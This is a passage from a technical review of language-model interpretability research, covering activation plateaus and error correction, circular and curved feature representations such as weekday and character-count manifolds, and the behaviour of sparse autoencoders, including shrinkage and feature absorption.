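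They first moved from real activations toward different kinds of target and recorded where the final activation changed fastest. The average distance to that point was 20.6 for real targets, 21.7 for structured ones, 24.8 for simple ones and 26.2 for Gaussian ones. Some of the difference arose because the targets were at different distances from the starting points. When they measured progress as a fraction of the distance to the target, the structured targets behaved only slightly more like real ones than the simple targets did.

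The second test started from the artificial activations and moved toward random points. Neither the structured nor the simple activations had plateaus as pronounced as those around real activations. The structured ones were about as sensitive as the Gaussian ones, and the simple ones were even more sensitive. Errors in the autoencoder's reconstructions explained little of the difference from real activations. Either the latents are not the features that the model corrects, or a plateau depends on which features occur together. Toy models that assume independent features and correct each one separately leave out the second possibility.

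### A test for feature-specific correction

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim ask whether a model is more sensitive to two candidate feature directions than to mixtures of them. They rotate an activation vector a toward a direction d without changing its length:

a(α) = cos(α) a + sin(α) ‖a‖ u,

where u is the part of d perpendicular to a, scaled to length 1. In Gemma-2-9B, they made this change at layer 2 and measured how far the activation moved at layer 40, the second-to-last. They took the median over 30 short texts and recorded the angle at which it crossed a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half of the smaller of the two peak responses.

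They model the response to a disturbance v as

R(v) = F(Σᵢ cᵢ |wᵢ·v|^p),

where the wᵢ are feature directions of length 1, the cᵢ are their sensitivities and F is any increasing function. The p-th root of the sum is a weighted L^p norm of the disturbance's feature components. If only two perpendicular directions matter, the threshold is reached along the curve

(x/x₀)^p + (y/y₀)^p = 1.

x and y are the components of the disturbance along the two directions, and x₀ and y₀ are the amounts needed along each direction alone. The curve is an ellipse when p = 2 and approaches a rectangle as p increases.

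Suppose that a disturbance of length 1 is enough along either direction. An evenly mixed disturbance of length s has a component of s/√2 along each, so it reaches the threshold when 2(s/√2)^p = 1, or

s = 2^(1/2 − 1/p).

This is 1 for p = 2, 1.05 for p = 2.3 and 1.12 for p = 3. If each direction had a completely independent threshold, p would be infinite and s would be 1.41.

### Why an exponent of 2 is not enough

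With p = 2, the sum inside F is a quadratic form vᵀAv, where A is the sum of the matrices cᵢwᵢwᵢᵀ. For any two perpendicular directions d₁ and d₂, the form's values at the mixtures (d₁ + d₂)/√2 and (d₁ − d₂)/√2 have the same sum as its values at d₁ and d₂. A model with p = 2 therefore cannot be more sensitive to both pure directions than to both mixtures. In m dimensions, A has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so it can single out at most m directions.

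The exponent has a large effect when there are many features. For example, there might be 100,000 equally sensitive features with random directions in 1,000 dimensions. For p = 2, a disturbance of length 1 in a random direction gives a sum of about 100, because each feature contributes about 1/1,000. A disturbance of the same length along a feature direction gives about 101, only 1% more. For p = 4, the many small overlaps contribute much less, so the sums are about 0.3 for a random direction and 1.3 for a feature direction. Every feature direction then stands out from random directions, even though there are 100 times as many features as dimensions.

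### The measured exponents

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested three kinds of candidate feature direction. The first was a set of 33 contrastive directions, covering 14 concepts, ten natural languages and nine programming languages. Each is the average difference in activations between matched texts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second was the most active latents of a sparse autoencoder. The third came from MELBO, a method that searches for disturbances with the largest effect on later activations.

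The baselines were random directions, principal components and random differences. A random difference is the average of 30 differences between unrelated activations, so it has a realistic covariance but no shared concept.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval | Median p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 | 2.30 |
| Autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 | 2.19 |
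| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 | 2.16 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 | 2.02 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 | 1.97 |

The contrastive directions give the strongest evidence. When the researchers gradually rotated them toward random directions, the exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The result for contrastive directions held in five other models: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B. It also held at other layers, with other thresholds and for other measures of the response. The researchers tested the autoencoder latents only in Gemma-2-9B, and the interval for MELBO barely excludes 2.

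The effect is small. With an exponent of 2.3, an even mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure disturbance to have the same impact. A toy network with known features suggests that imperfect directions could be one reason the effect is so small. Dmitry Vaintrob designed the network to remove noise from inputs with two active binary features. It has 1,024 neurons and 4, 8 or 16 times as many features. Each neuron applies the function tanh³(z), which maps 0.1 to 0.001 and 1 to 0.44, so small errors almost disappear. The weights are random, with only their density and two overall scale factors tuned.

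For the true feature directions in this network, p was between 3 and 3.4. It was between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the true ones, and 2 for random directions. The values in language models could therefore be low because the candidate directions only approximate the features.

The toy network omits a second effect that could lower the measured exponent. Each of its features has its own input coordinate, so the feature directions are perpendicular where the disturbance enters. In a language model they probably overlap, and the fit leaves out the contributions of all features outside the tested pair. These contributions add about the same amount for pure and mixed disturbances, which hides part of the difference between the two. In the example with 100,000 random directions, a true exponent of 3.4 would give a fitted exponent of about 2.3.

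An exponent above 2 is not enough to identify a feature. In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the highest exponents and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva also reports a test on Qwen3.6-27B using directions from Anthropic's J-lens, which assigns a direction to each token. These directions did not appear privileged, while contrastive directions in the same model did. The J-lens had seemed to work well in other respects, so the result made the researchers less confident in both the J-lens and their own test.

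### Attracting basins

In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) studied how layers stretch and compress activation space. They sent circles of activation vectors of equal length through a few layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how fast the output moved along each circle. The output moved slowly near real activations and faster between them. They describe the slow areas as attracting basins, because the layers bring vectors inside them closer together relative to those outside.

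Two real activations usually had a fast-moving barrier between them, whereas two artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones usually shared a basin. A randomly chosen real pair had a higher barrier than a randomly chosen Gaussian pair 94% to 98% of the time, depending on the model.

Real activations normally grow moderately in length from layer to layer, but artificial ones often shrank at first. Their growth then gradually approached the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the model moving these activations into more natural regions. That would be a kind of error correction, but length alone cannot show whether the features also return to their correct values.

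The basins affect behaviour. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single position of a harmless response into the refusal basin made the model refuse the request. Llama 3.1 8B had separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. Finlayson and colleagues used these basins to choose how far to push English activations toward Chinese, aiming for the slowest point of the neighbouring basin.

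On 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, the model's top prediction was still non-Chinese 17.2% of the time with a fixed push. Tuning one overall strength for the push lowered this to 11.2%, and using the basins lowered it further to 10.6%. The best possible strength for each token would have given 4.4%. On other web text, the basins helped more, lowering the rate from 8.2% to 6.6%. The basins' positions therefore contain useful information, although tuning the overall strength produced most of the improvement.

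### Other explanations for plateaus

Some plateaus could come from how researchers measure the output. Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence gives a step-like curve even when they change the activation just before the output, where no layers remain to correct anything. Suppose a model chooses between two words and the difference between their scores falls steadily from 5 to −5. After 30% of this fall, the probability of the first word has dropped only from 99% to 88% and the KL divergence has reached 2% of its final value, so a confident prediction looks stable at first. This measurement effect cannot explain the plateaus in later activations, which is why most newer studies measure distances there.

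Normalization can also create apparent borders. Halfway along a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the vector is only 71% as long as at the ends. After rescaling to a fixed length, its direction changes twice as fast there as at the ends. Rotating the vector at constant length avoids this effect, at least where the disturbance enters.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) tested the role of normalization more directly, using a version of GPT-2 Large without it. The plateaus were almost identical to those in the standard model, so normalization is not necessary for plateaus. However, this version started as a standard GPT-2 model and was trained further after the normalization was removed, so the other layers may have taken over its role.

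Shinkle and Heimersheim traced the plateaus in the original model to its feed-forward blocks. Holding the outputs of these blocks constant along the path eliminated the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer. This fits error correction spread over many layers, but it also fits ordinary saturation, in which a nonlinear function changes little over part of its range. Untrained models lack stable regions, so the architecture alone does not produce them. Training could produce them because they help the model separate different predictions reliably, whether or not it uses superposition.

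The exponent test is harder to explain by saturation alone, because random directions pass through the same nonlinear functions and give an exponent of 2. But it provides little evidence about very small errors. For a small enough disturbance v, a smooth network's response is approximately the length of Jv, where J is a matrix of derivatives. The square of this length is a quadratic form, so the exponent p is 2 whatever the features are, unless the first-order response vanishes. Giglemiani and colleagues found that GPT-2's response before the jump is a sloping line, so the first-order response does not vanish there. Exponents above 2 therefore describe how a model leaves a plateau, while the theory mainly requires the model to remove small errors inside the plateau.

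The choice of directions also matters. More than half of the contrastive directions represent natural or programming languages. If each language has its own basin, a mixture of French and Python may lead to neither, which would raise p even without a separate correction step for each feature. MELBO has a different problem because it selects directions for their large effect. If two directions are separate peaks of sensitivity, the directions just beside them must be less sensitive. The autoencoder latents avoid both problems, so repeating that test in more models would be especially useful.

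Correction between layers may also be unrelated to interference. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families partly correct the previous layer's output. They suggest that one layer outputs several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit.

### Plateaus and continuous values

If a model gave the same output over a range of values of one feature, then jumped to a different output, this plateau would be strong evidence for discrete values. Most of the evidence is weaker. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction of length 1 typically has a component of only 1/64 along any particular curve. A model could therefore remove nearly all of a random disturbance while preserving movement along a curve that represents a continuous quantity. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention,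 as an alternative to their own explanation, that the layers may return activations to a lower-dimensional surface in this way.

A feature with continuous strengths can also produce a plateau along its direction if it starts at zero, because a cutoff can remove small errors there without rounding larger values. The toy network's test started from inactive features, and most of the concepts and languages in the language-model test were probably absent from its short texts. The models could therefore have produced these results by suppressing small false activations, without rounding the strengths of active features.

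The jumps between two real activations look more discrete, since each end of the path is stable. But these paths usually connect activations for different final tokens, soon after the model processes them. Tokens are discrete, so a model never receives an input halfway between "very" and "in". In the large comparison by Janiak and colleagues, the pairs with the sharpest jumps had different final tokens, while the pairs with the most gradual changes shared one. The jumps may therefore reflect the discrete vocabulary more than how the model represents intensities, dates or numbers.

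Finlayson and colleagues likewise expect a more complicated picture for very similar activations, such as those for one token in slightly different contexts, which may lie on a low-dimensional surface. A more direct test would take a quantity known to vary continuously and compare the effects of equal steps along the curve that represents it and away from that curve. If the model rounds the quantity, small steps of either kind should have little effect. If it corrects errors while keeping the quantity continuous, only small steps away from the curve should have little effect.

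## Features that are circles and curves

In the toy models described so far, each feature has one direction, and its value is a strength along that direction. A network can also mark a value by a position on a curve. For example, it could represent the day of the week as an angle θ on a circle and add

r(cos θ · w₁ + sin θ · w₂)

to the activation vector, where w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular directions of length 1 and r is the strength with which a day is present. Such a curve, or a surface with the same role, is a feature manifold.

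On a circle, the angle represents a feature's value and the distance from the origin represents its strength. On a single direction, one number represents both, so a temperature of 0 looks the same as no temperature at all. The days of the week all lie at the same distance r from the circle's origin, so a nonlinear step could discard short vectors as interference without erasing any day. Normalization also leaves the angle unchanged, but noise can still shift it, as it can any continuous value.

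### Features that do not split into simpler ones

Two coordinates may just be two ordinary features side by side. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, therefore define an irreducible multidimensional feature. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits this vector into two parts, a and b, that meet one of these conditions:

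1. The parts are statistically independent. The latitude and longitude of place names might be an example.
2. The distribution is a mixture of two that don't overlap, and b is always zero in one of them. Dog breeds with a separate direction for each breed are an example.

Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition. Their coordinates cos θ and sin θ are uncorrelated but not independent, because if one is 1, the other must be 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent. Also, no straight line contains more than two points of the circle.

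Real data rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues use two scores. One is the smallest mutual information (a measure of dependence) between the parts under any rotation. The other is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line. They applied both to 1,000 clusters of sparse-autoencoder latents from GPT-2. Among the top 28 were three clusters in which they had already noticed circles, for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century.

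A good score is weak evidence that the values are continuous. With the band width Engels and colleagues used, the best band contains about 22% of the points on a complete circle and 29% of the points in seven equal clusters at the corners of a heptagon.

### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues tested whether models use these circles by giving the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, so having a circle in the activations is not enough for a model to do calendar arithmetic.

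The researchers then found the plane in which the activations at the day's name form a circle. They moved the activation to another day's position in this plane and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers of Mistral and Llama, this changed the answer almost as strongly as replacing the layer's whole activation at that word. In Mistral, they also tried positions inside and outside the circle, and found that the model reads the day from the position's angle.

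These interventions show how a model reads the starting day, but not how it adds the offset. The model could rotate the circle by the right number of days, as small networks trained on modular addition do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a different method in Llama-3.1-8B. The months form a circle at the input, but the model then adds them as ordinary numbers, so four months after June becomes 6 + 4 = 10. It does this with features that repeat with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and it uses the same neurons for months, weekdays and hours.

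Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether improving these number circles would improve the answers. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of their month questions, which had offsets of up to 95 months. They trained a small set of extra weights to move the starting month and the offset closer to ideal positions on the circles, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% they reached by training on the answers.

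However, copying only the improved circle coordinates into the original model raised its accuracy to just 37.3%. Copying the 16 directions that had changed most recovered most of the improvement. Training on the circles therefore helped mainly through changes outside them.

### Why curvature helps

Suppose a network has to represent the counts from 1 to 150, with neighbouring counts at least 1 apart so that noise doesn't turn one count into another. If it uses a single direction and starts at zero, the largest count needs a vector of length 150. Centring the values on zero reduces this to about 75.

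On a circle, neighbouring points are 2R sin(π/150) apart, where R is the radius. Setting this distance to 1 gives

R = 1/(2 sin(π/150)) ≈ 23.9.

Every count now has a length of 23.9. With two more dimensions, the curve can wind back and forth within a much smaller space. Let t = 2πn/150 for count n, and use the coordinates

2(cos t, sin t, cos 12t, sin 12t).

Neighbouring counts are still about 1 apart, but every vector has a length of only 2.8. However, some distant counts are also close together. Counts that differ by 12 are only about 1.1 apart, so noise can now cause an error of 12 almost as easily as an error of 1.

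A circle also makes it easy to compare two values. The dot product of the points for counts a and b is R² cos(2π(a − b)/150), which depends only on their difference and is largest when they are equal. Rotating the point for a forward by five steps moves the peak to b = a + 5. If the counts lie along a single direction instead, the product is ab, which keeps growing with b and so has no peak at b = a.

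*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) investigates another possible reason for extra curvature, that it lets a model compare curves from different domains with a simple mapping.

A linear probe can be very accurate even when the representation is strongly curved. For example, if values are spread evenly over half a circle, a linear probe recovers them with an R² of 96/π⁴ ≈ 0.986.

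### Counting characters in Claude

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces such a curve through a complete computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. When text is wrapped at a fixed width, the model has to predict a line break if the next word won't fit. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. The input contains no character counts, so the model has to work out both the line width and its position in the line.

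The researchers rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variance in six dimensions. A linear probe had an R² of 0.985, almost the same as for the half circle, even though the averages did not lie along a straight line.

Two tests showed that the model uses this curve. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. In the "aluminum" example, replacing only the six-dimensional part of the average activation for 42 characters with that of another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

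The model then compares the count with the line width, which it stores at the line break that ends each line. An attention head takes one vector from the current position and one from each earlier position, and attends most where their dot product is largest. Heads that the researchers call boundary heads rotate the curve for the current count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. This works for any line width because the match depends only on the difference between the width and the count.

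One boundary head alone is ambiguous because its output is similar for some different numbers of remaining characters, such as 5 and 17. Other heads use different offsets, and together their outputs form a two-dimensional curve on which the numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced. Removing or replacing this curve had the same effect on line breaks as the earlier tests.

Finally, the model has to compute whether the next word fits on the line. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a weighted sum with a cutoff can check whether the word is longer than the remaining space. On real text, this readout scored a position with a line break higher than one without 91% of the time. The model thus keeps both lengths as graded quantities until the final yes-or-no step.

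Some of the attention heads usually attend to the previous line break but switch to the string "@@" when it marks a position in a listing of code changes. The researchers therefore inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example, which shifted these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. They also inserted 180 other two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or delimiters.

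The curve also produces a kind of interference between values of the same quantity. As two counts move apart, their similarity falls, becomes negative, then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues show that such ripples are unavoidable when many values, each meant to be similar only to nearby values, share a few dimensions. The smaller peaks have little effect on attention because it gives far more weight to the largest match.

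Some evidence also comes from models other than Claude. Todd and colleagues describe a helix-like curve for character counts in Llama-3.1-8B. Training the model to make this curve more regular reduced its average line-break error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while training on the line breaks themselves reduced it to 4.6. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that model size alone does not determine how well open models perform this task.

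### Helices, maps and the night sky

Language models can represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line with circles of different periods. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), removing the helix dimensions harmed addition about as much as removing the entire layer. But other numerical tasks required additional structure, so the helix did not capture everything the models represent about numbers.

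The periods of these circles depend on how people write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models to add numbers written in different bases. The base-10 model learned remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and the base-15 model learned those for 3, 5 and 15. The base-16 model did no better than chance. The paper attributes this difference to the fact that 10 and 15 can be split into smaller factors with no common divisor above 1, but 16 cannot.

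*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) searches for the functions of a quantity that a linear readout can predict best, which need not be the obvious coordinates. For dates, the best function was almost exactly the year. For places in the United States, three functions of location were considerably easier to predict than the rest. Earlier work had tested only latitude and longitude.

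A curved representation can also be a two-dimensional surface. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that linear readouts could recover the positions of objects on the celestial sphere from the activations of seven open models. The best median errors were between 12 and 21 degrees in six of the models. Recovering the positions this way does not show that the models use them.

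### Are the points between weekdays meaningful?

If the seven weekdays lie on a smooth curve, the points between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" moved the activation toward Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it toward Tuesday.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations in Llama-3.1-8B from one day of the week to another along a fitted curve. The output passed through the days in order. When they moved along a straight line instead, the output jumped between days that were not neighbours. They found the same contrast for months, letters and ages. Across the four tasks, the curved path kept the outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs.

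Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle nevertheless behaves like seven discrete states. Wurgaft and colleagues had changed the activations at layer 28 of 32, close to the output, where gradually changing the activation leads fairly directly to a gradual change in the word probabilities. When Gupta and colleagues changed the activations at layer 2 instead, the activations in later layers changed very little near each weekday and quickly in between, as with activation plateaus. Part of this pattern came from the output scores of the weekday names, but a weaker pattern remained without them.

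They also looked for inputs that might naturally fall between two days:

- Clock times shifted the angle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring weekdays were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size outside the circle's plane shifted it by one to two hours.
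- Uncertainty between two days, as in "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", moved activations toward the centre but left them near one of the two days.
- In ordinary web text, activations for the same weekday varied widely. Most of this variation came from the preceding words, which shifted all seven weekdays together. After the researchers subtracted the shared shift, seven clear clusters remained.

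The angle on the weekday circle shifts with the time of day, but the model doesn't seem to use the shift to determine the time, which weakens the evidence from Engels and colleagues. The circle still represents which days are neighbours, even if the model doesn't use the points between them. Weekdays are discrete, so the result may not extend to colours or character counts. In Claude, probes for the character count had a typical error of 5, so the activations for neighbouring counts overlap instead of forming separate clusters.

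### Circles that do not come from co-occurrence

The month circle in the bag-of-words autoencoder comes from words that occur together. Prieto and colleagues distinguish this case from circles that represent a number. A presence-coding feature is a binary property, such as "this word is present", that a linear classifier can detect. A value-coding feature is a real number, such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle, that a linear readout can recover. Plotting several value-coding features together can reveal a circle or a map even when no inputs are correlated.

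The test used two small networks. One learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The other received pairs of cities from the 1,000 most populous in the United States and had to give their relative position, such as "Seattle is north-west of Denver". Each pair appeared only once in the training and test data combined, so the circle or map could not come from some numbers or cities appearing together more often than others.

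A linear probe predicted the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on with an R² of 0.98. The researchers then kept only the directions for the coordinates, or for the sines and cosines in modular addition, and replaced the rest of the embedding with its mean. This removed more than 90% of the dimensions. In a separate test, they removed only the directions that encode these values.

| What remained of the embedding | Accuracy on city positions | Accuracy on modular addition |
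|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

The city task has four possible answers, so 22.4% accuracy is no better than guessing. The value-coding directions are therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for both tasks. The rest of the embedding also contributes, since removing it increased the loss on the city task about fivefold.

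Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds apart by checking whether an arrangement matches the co-occurrence statistics. This test shows where a circle comes from, but not how the network uses it. In language models, co-occurrence can explain the circle of months, and interventions by Engels and colleagues show that later layers also use the circle to determine the month.

### Do curves refute linear directions?

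Whether circular features contradict the linear representation hypothesis depends on the version of the hypothesis. Engels and colleagues split it into two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a single line, and the second is that activation vectors are sparse sums of features. Their circles contradict only the first. They propose instead that activation vectors are sums of low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly perpendicular. The circles are still linear in the sense that each lies in a plane.

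The original formula h = Wf still holds if cos θ and sin θ count as two separate features, but the assumption that features are independent fails. The two values are almost always nonzero together, and their squares always add up to 1. Even so, a circle of radius 1 adds the same average squared interference to a random readout as a single feature of strength 1. But to recover the angle as a single number, the network needs two readouts and a nonlinear step to combine them.

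*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that researchers use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for several different claims, and that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law.

A deeper disagreement is whether the basic units are one-dimensional features or manifolds. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues for one-dimensional features. It plots dates using only how strongly each of twelve month-related sparse autoencoder latents is active, ignoring the latents' directions, and the dates still form a curve. The paper concludes that the curve comes from correlations among one-dimensional features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) instead treats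 a single direction as a special case of a manifold.

The operations a network performs on a curve help show whether to treat it as one object or as a set of discrete features. Rebuilding the curve from latents cannot settle the question, because enough latents will approximate any curve. The boundary heads in Claude rotate a whole curve at once, which favours treating it as one object. The weekday circle has seven clusters and the network makes little use of the space between them, so discrete features describe it at least as well as a single object does.

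### Covering a curve with discrete features

Even the character count in Claude can be described with discrete features. Gurnee and colleagues found ten latents that each respond to a range of counts. The ranges widen as the count grows, and they overlap, so two latents are usually active at a time. Activations reconstructed from these ten latents alone closely matched the curve, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

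To see why so few latents are enough, consider two neighbouring latents whose directions are an angle φ apart on a circle. The point at angle x from the first is exactly

[sin(φ − x)/sin φ] · (first direction) + [sin x/sin φ] · (second direction).

As x grows, the first strength falls smoothly and the second rises. The latents in Claude follow a similar pattern.

The set of latents is discrete, but their strengths have to be continuous. If each latent could only be on or off, and at most two neighbouring latents could be on together, ten latents could distinguish only 19 of the 150 counts. Describing the count with a discrete set of latents therefore doesn't justify applying results about binary features to it.

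The discrete and geometric descriptions can account for the same activations, but the geometric one may be much simpler. With ten latents for the count and ten for the line width, the discrete description of a boundary head would involve 100 pairwise interactions, whereas the geometric description needs a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra complexity a "complexity tax". They still needed the latents to find the curve. Their first attempts, with one-dimensional linear probes, failed because they didn't yet know which quantities the model represents or where to look for them.

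## Sparse autoencoders on synthetic and real activations

The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the main practical method that relies on the toy model of superposition. If activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions, a model trained to reconstruct each vector from a few learned directions should learn the feature directions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, base this expectation on compressed sensing, the theory behind basis pursuit. But basis pursuit starts from known directions, whereas an SAE has to learn both the directions and the feature values from activations alone. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) note in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that, under weak assumptions, this problem can have several equally good solutions and finding the best one is computationally hard.

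### Encoder, decoder and penalty

An SAE with n latents computes

z = ReLU(Uh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

The encoder turns the activation vector h into n latent strengths z, and the decoder adds up the columns of D in proportion to those strengths. Training minimizes the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The second term is the sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty because it adds up absolute values (here just the strengths themselves, which are never negative). The columns of D have length 1 because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns. Researchers typically use between 8 and 256 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions.

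The decoder relies on the assumption that each feature has one direction and that the contributions of different features sum. The encoder applies a linear readout and a cutoff to each latent separately, so it works only if interference is small enough for the cutoff to remove. The sparsity penalty is useful only if few features are active at once. None of these conditions requires binary values, but the penalty affects binary and continuous values differently.

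Suppose only one feature is active, with value f, and the SAE has learned its direction exactly. The best strength for its latent minimizes (f − z)² + λz, which gives z = f − λ/2, or 0 if f is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the SAE reconstructs a value of 1 as 0.9, a value of 0.3 as 0.2, and anything up to 0.1 as 0. This shrinkage is a constant factor for a binary feature, so one can correct it after training. With a continuous feature, adding λ/2 to every active latent restores values above λ/2, but the rest stay at 0.

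Later designs separate the decision to activate a latent from the estimate of its strength. The Gated SAE applies the L1 penalty only to the decision. A TopK SAE keeps the k strongest latents on each input, a BatchTopK SAE keeps k per input on average, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a cutoff for each latent and leaves values above it unchanged. According to Shi and colleagues, the Gated design removed the average shrinkage in its main tests, and at many places in the network it needed only about half as many active latents for the same accuracy. Most of the improvement came from better directions, so the L1 penalty had been distorting the directions as well as the strengths. Human raters found the latents about as interpretable as before.

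### Recovery with known answers

SAEs have succeeded in one respect, finding many latents that people can describe. Early SAEs for small language models had latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers have since trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and one with 34 million on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only about 12 million of those 34 million ever became active.

Board games allow a stricter test because researchers know the position on the board. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. The best SAEs reconstructed the board with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.01 for SAEs trained on an untrained transformer. Linear probes trained on labelled positions reached 0.98.

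On synthetic data, researchers also know the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average, and trained SAEs with the same number of latents and the same average number active. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions. A BatchTopK SAE recovered only three directions but explained about 67% of the variance. When feature frequencies differed by a factor of up to 20,000, TopK recovered 43% of the directions. The other three SAE designs tested recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common features.

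This test shows that good reconstruction does not imply recovery, though the case is very crowded. Typical interference is √(20/100) ≈ 0.45 for features with strengths near 1, so a cutoff would often fail even if the encoder used the true directions. Basis pursuit would also be near its limit, because k ln(d/k) is about 101, slightly more than the number of dimensions.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and 34 active on average. Many of the features form hierarchies, some are correlated, and their frequencies range from 40% down to 0.05%. The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The best SAE detected active features with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 0.88, compared with 0.974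 for linear probes. Every feature has a single direction and there is no added noise, so SAEs can fail even when the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied how much feature strengths differ from one input to the next. With more variation, the SAEs learned more accurate directions, because large values make a direction easier to find. But they became worse at detecting when a feature was active, because small values are hard to tell apart from interference.

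SAEs with a better encoder, matching pursuit, explained the most variance. As the features became more crowded, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their directions became less accurate. They were using accidental overlaps between feature directions to rebuild the activations. Vompa's better reconstructions with matching pursuit in Qwen3-4B are therefore not, by themselves, evidence of better features.

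### Hierarchy and absorption

The simplest toy models use independent features, but some real features imply others. For example, the word "short" starts with S. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors for the features "starts with S" and "is the word short", respectively. If both features are binary, the activation vector is 0, w₁ or w₁ + w₂.

An SAE with one latent per feature activates both latents on "short", at a total strength of 2. It can lower the penalty and still reconstruct perfectly by giving the second latent the direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and making the first latent respond to w₁ − w₂. On "short", the first latent is then inactive and the second has strength √2. As a result, the latent for "starts with S" has an exception that nobody would guess from its other activations, which researchers call absorption.

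In an example from the language model Gemma-2-2B, Shi and colleagues describe a latent that detected words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but did not activate on "short". A latent for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the model's score for the correct first letter by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while removing any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. Average absorption rates rose to about 35% in wider and sparser SAEs. These rates come only from spelling tasks and depend on thresholds the researchers set by hand.

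Continuous strengths change when absorption helps an SAE. If the two features have independent strengths f₁ and f₂, the absorbing SAE's first latent has activation ReLU(f₁ − f₂). An L1 penalty still favours this code, so the first latent is too weak rather than inactive. But when f₁ is larger than f₂, both latents are active, so absorption doesn't help an SAE that limits the number of active latents. When f₁ is smaller, the reconstruction is wrong. Absorption in a TopK SAE is therefore easiest when features are binary or their strengths rise and fall together.

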